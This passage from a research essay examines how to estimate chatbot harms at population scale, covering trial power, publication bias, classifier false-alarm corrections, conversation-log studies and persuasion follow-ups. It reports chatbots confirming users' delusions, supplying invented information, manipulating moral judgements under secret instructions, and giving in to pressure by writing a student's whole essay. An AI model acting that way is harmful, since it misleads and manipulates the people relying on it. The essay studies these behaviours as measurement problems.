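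The published results suggest that this had happened. DellaVigna and Linos counted over four times as many academic papers with a strongest result just above the threshold for significance as just below it. They estimated that trials without a significant result were a tenth as likely to be published, either because journals rejected them or because researchers never wrote them up. They calculated that without this selection, the average effect in the journals would have been 3.9 points. Selection would then explain about two thirds of the gap, and most of the rest would come from differences between the nudges. For example, academic researchers more often met people in person, whereas the nudge units tended to send letters and emails.

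The correction is uncertain, with a standard error of 1.9 points. In a 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos had put the corrected average at 3.2 points and concluded that selection could explain the whole gap. Both versions indicate that the published average was far too high.

The academic trials may also have been so small because researchers expected large effects and saw little reason to recruit thousands of people. In a survey, the median academic researcher predicted that the nudge units' trials would show an effect of 4 points, while the median practitioner predicted 1.95. Chatbot research could have the same problem, and multiplying an exaggerated published effect by 1.2 billion users would multiply the exaggeration too.

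### Why more data cannot replace randomisation

Companies already hold records on hundreds of millions of people, but comparing users with non-users in those records is not a reliable substitute for the trial. With 100 million people in each group, the standard error would be only 0.00014 SD. If the users already differed from the non-users by 0.01 SD, the estimate would be off by 0.01 SD, about 70 times the standard error. The confidence interval would then be very narrow but would miss the true effect.

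A confounder such as loneliness can easily produce a bias of 0.01 SD. If lonely people score 0.5 SD higher on a measure of anxiety, this bias arises when the share of lonely people is two percentage points higher among users than among non-users (0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01). Researchers can ignore a bias that small when they look for an effect of 0.5 SD, but here it is as large as the effect they are looking for.

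Advertisers have struggled with this problem for years. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments with large US retailers and financial firms. In a typical retail campaign, customers spent an average of $7 over the period, with an SD of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. To earn a 25% return, the advertisements had to raise spending by 35 cents a person. Detecting that effect (d = 0.0047) takes about 720,000 people per group, by the formula. An experiment with 200,000 people in total would miss it 74% of the time, even with a one-sided test. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, reported that the median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide.

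Lewis and Rao argued that comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who did not would be even worse, because companies show advertisements to people who are already likely to buy. In their example, an advertisement pays for itself if one viewer in 6,000 buys because of it, and the targeted viewers are 10% more likely to buy even without seeing it. They put the bias at 600 times the true effect, which is right if 10% means ten percentage points (0.1 ÷ 1/6,000). If it means a 10% relative rise from a starting probability of 1 in 100, the bias is only six times the true effect, which would still make the comparison useless.

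Adjustment for measured differences would have to be almost perfect. In the typical campaign, advertising accounted for only about five millionths of the variation in sales, so an unmeasured factor that accounted for as much could double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Studies of rollouts and outages avoid some of these differences because they use changes in access that users did not choose.

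A company that runs a platform can run randomised experiments large enough to detect very small effects. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment that reduced the number of positive or negative posts seen by 689,003 Facebook users. People who saw fewer negative posts then used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones in their own posts. Splitting that many people into two equal groups would give 80% power to detect an effect of about d = 0.007. The experiment had more than two groups, so it was somewhat less sensitive.

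The researchers concluded that emotions spread between people without direct contact. But their evidence was the words people posted, and someone who sees cheerful posts may write more cheerfully without feeling happier. A very large sample can show that word use changed slightly, but not what that change means for people's lives.

The experiment also caused an outcry. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, a passage in a textbook on digital research, gives two main reasons, which are that participants had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's ordinary terms of service and that no outside body had carried out a meaningful ethical review. The journal, PNAS, responded with an *Editorial Expression of Concern* (2014). A chatbot company testing for a small harm in the same way would face a harder ethical problem, because it would be exposing people to something it suspected was harmful. Withholding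 a feature is easier to defend, and the deactivation experiment shows that people will agree to it.

### How to detect smaller effects with fewer people

Adjusting for earlier measurements is usually the easiest way to reduce the required sample. If the correlation between people's scores before and after the trial is ρ, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.7, the sample for d = 0.01 falls from 157,000 per group to about 80,000, and with 0.9 it falls to about 30,000. This works well for stable traits such as loneliness or political opinions, but much less well for rare events such as suicide attempts, which earlier measurements predict poorly.

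Researchers can also combine trials that measure the same outcome against a similar alternative. A hundred such trials with 1,570 people per group contain as many people as one trial with 157,000 per group. The nudge units' trials gave an average effect of 1.4 points with a standard error of 0.3. That average is trustworthy mainly because the units kept a record of every trial, including the 87% that never appeared in a paper. Combining only the published trials would have produced a precise but inflated average. Trials of chatbots are harder to combine because companies change their models so often that two trials a year apart may test different products.

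Better measurement also reduces the number of participants needed. If half of the variation in a questionnaire's scores is noise, such as people's mood on the day they answer, a study needs twice as many people as it would with a perfect measure. Asking several times and averaging the answers removes much of that noise. For rare harms, researchers can count a more common warning sign instead. If the sign affects 1 person in 100, detecting a 10% rise takes about 163,000 people per group instead of 16.5 million. The result is useful only if a rise in the warning sign reliably comes with a rise in the harm.

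## What can error rates and conversation logs show about harm at scale?

A trial to detect a rare harm may need millions of people, but the companies that run chatbots already have records of a huge number of conversations. The simplest way to use them is to measure how often a problem occurs in a sample and multiply that rate by the total number of conversations. Outsiders can make a similar estimate by asking an AI system questions and checking its answers.

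### Wrong answers in Google search

Google often shows an AI Overview, a short answer written by an AI model, above its search results. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* describes a test that the startup Oumi ran for the New York Times. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches from SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions. The answers were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google upgraded the underlying model. In *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, Sims multiplied an error rate of one in ten by Google's 5 trillion searches a year and estimated more than 57 million wrong answers an hour.

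Sampling error hardly affects this figure, since 4,326 searches are enough to estimate the 9% error rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. The assumption that every search produces an AI Overview is a bigger problem. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of 55,393 queries, found one for only 13.7% of them. With that share and a 9% error rate, the total falls to about 7 million an hour.

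The error rate may not apply to ordinary searches. Google objected that the SimpleQA questions do not resemble what people look up, and that some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong. Oumi also used AI to check the answers. If its checker wrongly rejected 3 in 100 correct answers, nearly a third of the apparent errors would be the checker's mistakes.

Error rates also depend on what researchers count. In Oumi's February test, more than half of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them. The audit counted individual claims within answers and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of 98,020 claims. Both results can hold because an answer can contain several claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, an answer with seven claims would have at least one unsupported claim 56% of the time.

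### From a wrong answer to a harm

Turning a count of wrong answers into a count of harms takes three rates:

harm per answer = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that people act on × share of those actions that cause harm

People often report the first of these rates as if it were the last. Similarly, participants in a workshop summarised in the Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* asked researchers to distinguish harmful outcomes from the mechanisms that produce them.

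There is some evidence about how often people act on wrong AI answers. Landymore's *Analysis Finds That Google's AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation* cites a report that only 8% of users double-checked an AI's answer and an experiment in which people followed wrong answers nearly 80% of the time. But people may be more careful about a drug dose than about a question in an experiment.

If people did follow 80% of the 7 million wrong answers an hour, they would follow about 49 billion a year. If one in a million of those led to an injury, there would be 49,000 injuries a year, and if one in a billion did, there would be 49. Oumi's test did not measure what happened to anyone, so its results can't be used to choose between those totals. Even the correct total would include people who would have been injured anyway.

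### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment, which is harder to define than a factual error. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The team took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025.

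A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated three kinds of disempowerment potential in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

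| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms delusional beliefs or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. That is a fair illustration of scale, but a chatbot used mainly for companionship could have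 a very different rate.

A conversation with the potential for harm may not cause any. For example, Claude may confirm a delusion that the user later doubts, or one that the user already held firmly before the chat. Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* nevertheless reported that one conversation in 1,300 "led to reality distortion".

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in about 720 conversations (0.048%) and of actual action distortion in about 270 (0.018%). They think these are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the researchers had tested these two classifiers on only a handful of examples, so false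 alarms could have raised the figures.

When users rated conversations with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average where there were signs that users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, and those signs often included regret. But it stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. A company that relied on complaints to find harm would miss many of these users.

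Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 of them. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and it increased sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were released close to that time, but the rise took several months, and the researchers do not attribute it to any single cause.

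The share may have risen because people began rating different things. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations had this potential and 500 were complaints about basic mistakes. If better models halved the complaints, the same 50 conversations would make up 6.7% of the total instead of 5%. The share also rose within the highest-risk topics, which rules out a simple shift between topics but not a change in who gave ratings.

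### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October of that year, gives rates per user as well as per message.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
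| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The news site The Decoder applied these shares to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time and estimated that about 560,000 people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once. With 1.2 billion weekly users and the same shares, the figures would be 840,000 and 1.8 million, but OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods and users change.

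The first two rows mostly describe the condition of people who use ChatGPT. Many of the people counted there would have been suicidal or psychotic even if they had never used it, and a good answer may have helped some of them. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT, however, could not exist without the product, but it is not necessarily harmful.

Calculating a yearly share from a weekly one requires knowing whether the same people appear each week. If 0.15% of a fixed group of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly share is 0.15% if they are the same people every week and 7.8% if they are different people every week.

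Estimating how often ChatGPT fails these users requires the rate of bad answers. OpenAI reports that a model update cut the rate of answers falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%, but does not give the starting rate in its announcement. The standard is also somewhat uncertain, because the clinicians who judged the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### When most alarms are false

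OpenAI compares its task to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,300 has a serious problem, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In 1.3 million conversations there are 1,000 real cases, and the classifier catches 900 of them. It also flags 1,299 of the other 1,299,000 conversations. Of the 2,199 flagged conversations, 59% are false alarms, and the apparent rate is 1 in 591, more than twice the true rate.

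The flagged rate has two parts, the real cases that the classifier catches and the harmless conversations that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example this is (0.169% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.077%, which is 1 in 1,300 again. But the correction works only if researchers know the false alarm rate very precisely. The table shows how the corrected rate changes when they assume different false alarm rates for the same flagged rate.

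| Assumed false alarm rate | Corrected true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1 in 755 |
| 0.10% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.15% | about 1 in 4,700 |
| 0.17% | below zero, which is impossible |

An error in the detection rate matters much less. If the classifier caught 80% of cases instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be about 1 in 1,160.

People would have to read about 100,000 harmless conversations to measure a false alarm rate of 0.1% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. If they read only 10,000, they would expect 10 false alarms, and the interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%, which is wider than the range of rates in the table.

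Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. If researchers read 200 of them and found that 41% were real, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. With a detection rate of 90%, the corrected rate would lie between about 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 1,560. Researchers would still have to find out how many cases the classifier missed. They would also need users' permission to read private conversations.

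Sharma and colleagues tested their main classifier on 50 conversations, using 350 ratings from one person. The classifier matched that person's rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. This test is too small to measure a tiny false alarm rate. Even if the classifier had raised no false alarms on 50 harmless conversations, the true rate could have been as high as 6%.

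The main results set a tighter limit on the false alarm rate. The classifier rated only 0.076% of all conversations as severe for reality distortion, so its false alarm rate in that sample cannot have been much above that. But even a false alarm rate of 0.04% would matter. If the classifier also detected 90% of severe cases, the true rate would be about 1 in 2,500 conversations, roughly half the measured rate.

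Ratings that are off by one severity level could also matter. Moderate reality distortion potential occurred in 1 in 245 conversations, about five times as often as severe. If the classifier rated a tenth of the moderate conversations as severe, those conversations would make up about half of the severe count.

Some conversations appear to have been flagged by mistake. When the researchers grouped those in which users treated Claude as a master, one group included comments in computer code such as "Problem solved, my master". Another consisted of conversations in which users had made Claude call them master, the reverse of what the classifier was meant to find. The published rates also miss some real cases, since the small model used for screening removed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate test.

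### What a log leaves out

Even a perfect classifier would show only what people and chatbots wrote, not whether someone who planned to stop taking a medicine did stop, or recovered anyway.

Conversation logs also have no comparison group. If 1 in 1,300 conversations ends with the user more convinced of a conspiracy, the logs cannot show how many of those users would have become just as convinced by reading a forum.

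Many logs also count conversations rather than the people harmed. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 520 a year. If each conversation had a 1 in 1,300 chance of being a severe case, and that risk were the same for everyone, that person would have a 33% chance of at least one severe case in a year. If a small group of heavy users accounted for most cases, far fewer people would be affected, but much more often. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether cases were spread evenly or concentrated in a small group.

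People also use several AI products, and each company sees only the conversations in its own. Some users in the Claude sample believed they had a special cosmic role and cited other AI systems' answers as further proof. Anthropic's log would record only Claude's part in that belief. Adding up the affected users that different companies report would count such a person more than once.

### Testing with simulated users

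Researchers outside the companies can avoid the privacy problem by having one AI model play the user. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test of ten models on 809 measures, 460 of desirable behaviour and 349 of undesirable behaviour. Each measure has six scenarios, three with a teenager and three with an adult, for a total of 48,540 conversations across the ten models. In each conversation, the simulated user has a hidden aim, such as getting the model to make a decision for them, and another model judges the result.

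The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. In tests on physical health they avoided it in 34.9%, largely because they offered diagnoses or recommended medication without a clinician's involvement. Multiplying these failure rates by the number of users would be a mistake because the scenarios are stress tests. Experts thought that 70.9% of a sample of the conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. MIT Media Lab warns that the scores do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or how it affects people.

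The benchmark puts every model in the same situations, whereas the logs of two companies differ in their users as well as their models. False alarms also distort its results less. If a model fails half of all tests, wrongly failing it on 5% of the others raises the measured failure rate from 50% to 52.5%, a small error compared with those in the table above. It is less clear what counts as a failure, because outside experts often disagreed about particular measures, though their majority view matched the automated judge in 83.3% of cases.

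Researchers could use a benchmark failure rate to help estimate failures in ordinary use if they knew how often each tested situation arises. Suppose that 1 real conversation in 500 resembled the health scenarios and models failed 65.1% of those. These failures would occur in about 1 in 770 conversations overall. But real users may push less hard than simulated ones and reveal their aims more slowly. Some failures appeared only after several exchanges. In one simulated conversation, a model first asked for a student's own ideas but eventually supplied a thesis, an outline and a complete essay.

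## Do effects build up or fade when people use a chatbot again and again?

Most of the effects described so far come from one conversation or one answer. But many people use a chatbot every week for years, and whether the small effects add up to a large one depends on how much of each remains when the next occurs.

### A simple model

Suppose that each week's use moves a person's opinion by δ points, and that a share r of the accumulated effect survives to the next week. This share is the weekly retention. The total is δ after one week and δ + rδ after two. After n weeks it is

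total = δ × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = δ × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total levels off at δ/(1 − r). At that level, each week's use adds as much as fades that week. The table shows the totals when δ is 0.1 points.

| Weekly retention (r) | Total after 4 weeks | Total after a year | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 1.0 | 1 |
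| 0.99 | 0.39 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 5.2 | no limit |

For retention values of 0.9 or more, the totals after four weeks are almost the same, but the eventual totals are very different. Researchers could therefore measure the early effect accurately in a month-long trial and still know little about the eventual one.

By the same arithmetic, two weeks without a chatbot would remove 19% of the accumulated effect if r were 0.9, but only 2% if it were 0.99. The deactivation experiment may therefore have measured only part of the effect that earlier use had built up.

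In the model, δ and r stay constant, but people may respond less to something the more often they meet it, which psychologists call habituation. If r were 0.9 and each week's δ were 10% smaller than the last, the total would peak at about 0.39 points after nine or ten weeks and then fall towards zero. Reinforcement could instead make δ grow, because a user who comes to trust a chatbot may take more notice of each answer.

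The effect may also lead users to seek more conversations of the same kind. Suppose each point of accumulated effect leads a user to have extra conversations that add another g points a week. The total then levels off at δ/(1 − r − g). With δ = 0.1 and r = 0.9, raising g from 0 to 0.05 doubles the eventual total from 1 point to 2. If g is 0.1, the total keeps growing.

### Ten months after one conversation

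Hardly any experiments have followed people long enough to estimate retention over months. An exception is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with human persuaders, including elite debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with one of the persuaders, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

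In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them, about two thirds, rated the same proposals. For most, about ten months had passed.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The AI models kept about 14% of their effect, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. They had not registered the follow-up in advance, and the people who returned may differ from those who did not, although the AI models' advantage held up when the researchers checked for this. The confidence interval for the share of the effect retained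 is also wide, from about 3% to 26%.

A single follow-up can't show how the effect faded along the way. It may have lost the same share every week, or most of it may have gone within days and left a small permanent remainder. Both patterns could leave 14% after ten months, but they lead to very different totals for someone who has one such conversation every week:

| How each effect fades | Total after 1 year | Total after 5 years |
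|---|---|---|
| The same share disappears every week (r = 0.955) | 20δ | 22δ |
| 86% disappears in the first week and the rest stays | 8δ | 37δ |

δ cannot stay at 12.9 points in either pattern, because 22 × 12.9 is about 280 points and the scale ends at 100. Later conversations on the same subject must therefore add less, if only because a person who already agrees cannot agree much more.

Later conversations may also add less because the person has already heard the arguments. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The effect persisted when they shortened the AI model's replies, told participants that it would try to persuade them, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the model not to use facts and arguments. If the effect comes mostly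 from facts, repeating them should mainly remind people of what they have forgotten, which could maintain the effect without making it much larger.

### Effects that cannot fade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could raise money. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI model, a professional canvasser or a control chatbot. The AI model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and decided again how much to donate. Neither the AI model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

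The persuasion had apparently worn off, but the charity still had the money from the first decision. A donation, a resignation or a vote remains in place even if the opinion or mood behind it returns to where it was, so the effects of separate conversations on such outcomes add up as if r were 1.

People act on what chatbots tell them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

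Their well-being fell briefly after the conversation, but by the follow-up it was no different from the control group's. The advice may still have had lasting consequences that a well-being questionnaire would miss, such as a new job or a broken engagement. Everyone had only one session, so the trial provides evidence about how long an effect lasts, but not about whether the effects of repeated advice build up.

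### Studies that found no fading

Some researchers have found effects that seemed not to fade at all. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate, on a 9-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

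Among the 47 people who returned after about two weeks, average ratings in the leniency condition fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and were 6.81 at the follow-up. In the strictness condition, which applied to only 26 people, they rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the scenarios discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed. Ratings did not differ significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-up, so the data are better evidence that the effect lasted than that it grew. Teng and colleagues say that it grew stronger over the two weeks, based on larger standardised effect sizes at the follow-up.

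The design also makes it easier to find an apparently lasting effect because of regression to the mean. An unusually high or low rating is partly due to chance, so the same person's next rating tends to be closer to the average. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, the direction in which they would have drifted anyway, and this drift does not fade after two weeks. The neutral condition mixed high and low ratings, so their opposite drifts could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would be a simpler safeguard.

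A larger trial avoids this problem. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) randomly assigned 400 people to a conversation about intellectual humility (recognizing that one's beliefs may be wrong) or to an unrelated conversation of the same length. The first group's humility score rose 0.187 points more on a 7-point scale than the control group's, and the difference was unchanged after 14 days.

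The estimated change between the two measurements was about zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.09 points to a gain of the same size. The effect could therefore have shrunk by almost half in two weeks without the researchers detecting it. Participants had also spent the conversation learning what intellectual humility is and why it is useful, so some may have remembered which answers sounded humble.

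### A gain that disappeared within a week

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested whether a fact-checking chatbot could teach people to spot false captions on genuine photographs. They randomly assigned participants in the United States, India and Singapore to the chatbot, a written explanation, a set of links or no correction. The chatbot asked questions about the picture, the source and the evidence before giving a verdict. Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was slightly better than the control group at telling true claims from false ones (d = 0.097).

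A week later, when participants judged claims without help, the chatbot group had lost its advantage. Its score had fallen by 0.10 points on a 5-point scale relative to the control group's, a drop at least as large as the original gain of about 0.07. Jaidka and colleagues suspect that people trusted the chatbot's verdict without learning how to check a claim themselves, and that the chatbot may have left some of them worse off.

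The evidence for harm is weak. The p-value for the decline was 0.09, which implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 0.22 points to a gain of about 0.02. The researchers calculate that the follow-up had only 49% power. The safer conclusion is that they found no lasting benefit, rather than that the chatbot made people worse at the task.

### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers waited different lengths of time before measuring the effects. If an effect shrank by the same percentage every week and 14% of it remained after ten months, 91% would have remained after two weeks. Neither Teng and colleagues nor Mahjabin and Baten had enough participants to detect a 9% loss.

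The studies also measured different things. Jaidka and colleagues tested for a skill that people could apply to new claims without the chatbot, whereas the others asked participants the same questions about a subject they had discussed. Someone may stay persuaded about one policy without getting better at judging the next one.

How long an effect lasts probably also depends on what people hear afterwards. People who discussed a UK policy were likely to come across opposing arguments in the news over the next ten months, while participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment were unlikely to argue about its imaginary manager in the following two weeks. Outside a laboratory, where other people and media are also trying to persuade, opinions may therefore return to their earlier level faster than a two-week follow-up suggests.

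### Daily use for two to four weeks

Researchers can estimate r by following up with people after one conversation, but they can only tell whether δ stays the same by studying repeated use. Many participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies took part several times, but each session within a study covered a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound an effect.

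The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 of the university's first-semester students. Each day, one group chatted with a supportive AI "friend", another texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with the AI than after writing in the journal. But after two weeks, only the group that had texted another student was less lonely, and the chatbot group had done no better than the journal group. The improvements in mood apparently did not add up to a reduction in loneliness.

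With about 100 people in each group, a comparison of final scores would have 80% power only for differences of at least 0.4 SD, or somewhat smaller ones if the researchers adjusted for starting scores. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a small benefit or a small harm from the chatbot.

Repeated use can also leave people worse off once the system is gone. Jaidka and colleagues describe an experiment by Rani and colleagues in which 67 people completed a month of AI conversations designed to help them check the news. They were more accurate while they had the system, but four weeks after losing it they were less accurate than at the start. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that a chatbot's effect while people are using it may be the opposite of the effect that remains when they stop.

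Writing assistants could build up an effect because people are exposed to them much more often. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which AI writing assistants with a built-in bias shifted users' attitudes on social issues, even when users had been warned about it. If the effects added up, a hundred suggestions a week that each moved an opinion by 0.001 points, too little for anyone to notice, would add the same 0.1 points as the weekly use in the model above.

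### When people choose their own dose

In a longer trial, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot, holidays or the season caused these changes.

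The trial's better-known result is that participants who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But this may be because lonely people chat more, since participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which removes part of this problem, but the adjustment doesn't account for events during the month. If someone's relationship ended in the second week, that person might become lonelier and use the chatbot more, even if the chatbot had no effect on loneliness. The study also first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so the results leave out any change during that week.

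Letting participants choose how long to use the chatbot also weakens the comparisons between the randomised groups. People with the expressive voice used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Fang and colleagues found that both voice groups were slightly less lonely than the text group after adjusting for time spent. But typing for ten minutes a day was more unusual than talking for ten minutes, so the people who did it may have had a greater need for company. Comparing people with equal minutes can create a difference between groups that were alike when the trial began. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they used it, would avoid this.

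Surveys have the same weakness and no randomisation to limit it. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 20,847 people. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users scored about 1.1 points higher on a 27-point scale of depressive symptoms than people who never used AI. The odds of at least moderate symptoms were about 30% higher among people who used AI at least daily.

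Perlis and colleagues state that depression could explain this gap as well as AI could. In the survey, 12.5% of people with at least moderate symptoms used AI daily, compared with about 9.6% of everyone else. If depression led 3 in every 100 affected people to begin using AI daily, perhaps because they slept badly or had nobody to talk to, that would account for the whole difference.

One sign of a causal effect would be a dose-response relation, in which the outcome worsens steadily as exposure rises. People who used AI several times a day scored 0.9 points higher than non-users, a slightly smaller gap than for people who used it once a day. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is at most weak evidence against a causal effect, but it does not support one. The pattern also varies between surveys. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between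 how often students used AI and their depressive symptoms. Using it to search for information was associated with fewer symptoms, and using it for companionship with more.

### When chance chooses the dose

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising the amount of exposure. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service. The researchers randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups and kept them there for 21 months. The groups heard different numbers of advertisements, and the most exposed group heard more than twice as many as the least exposed.

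*Pandora Learns the Cost of Ads, and of Subscriptions* reports that listeners who heard more advertisements listened to Pandora less. Their measured sensitivity to advertisements was three times what a month-long experiment would have shown, according to the abstract of a seminar on the experiment at the Toulouse School of Economics, TSE (2019).

In the simple model, a threefold rise would fit a monthly retention of about two thirds, and the effect would almost reach its full size within a year. But *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, in which the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise and the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. One product's effects can therefore build up at different speeds, and the quickest to appear is not necessarily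 the largest.

Radio advertising differs from conversation, and nobody knows whether the effects of chatbots also triple between the first month and the second year. A chatbot company could find out by randomly varying something that changes how much people use its product, such as the number of reminders it sends, and keeping each user in the same group for a year or two. It would have to compare the groups as assigned, not by actual minutes of use, because users choose how much they use the product. The company would probably replace the underlying model several times during the experiment, so the result would describe the series of models, not any single one.

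## When is the total effect on society more or less than the individual effect times the number of users?

Multiplying the effect on one person by the number of users can give the wrong total even if researchers know that effect exactly.

### Winning people's attention

Persuasion experiments usually pay people to sit through a message, but a political campaign has to get their attention first. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both whether people receive a message and whether they then accept it.

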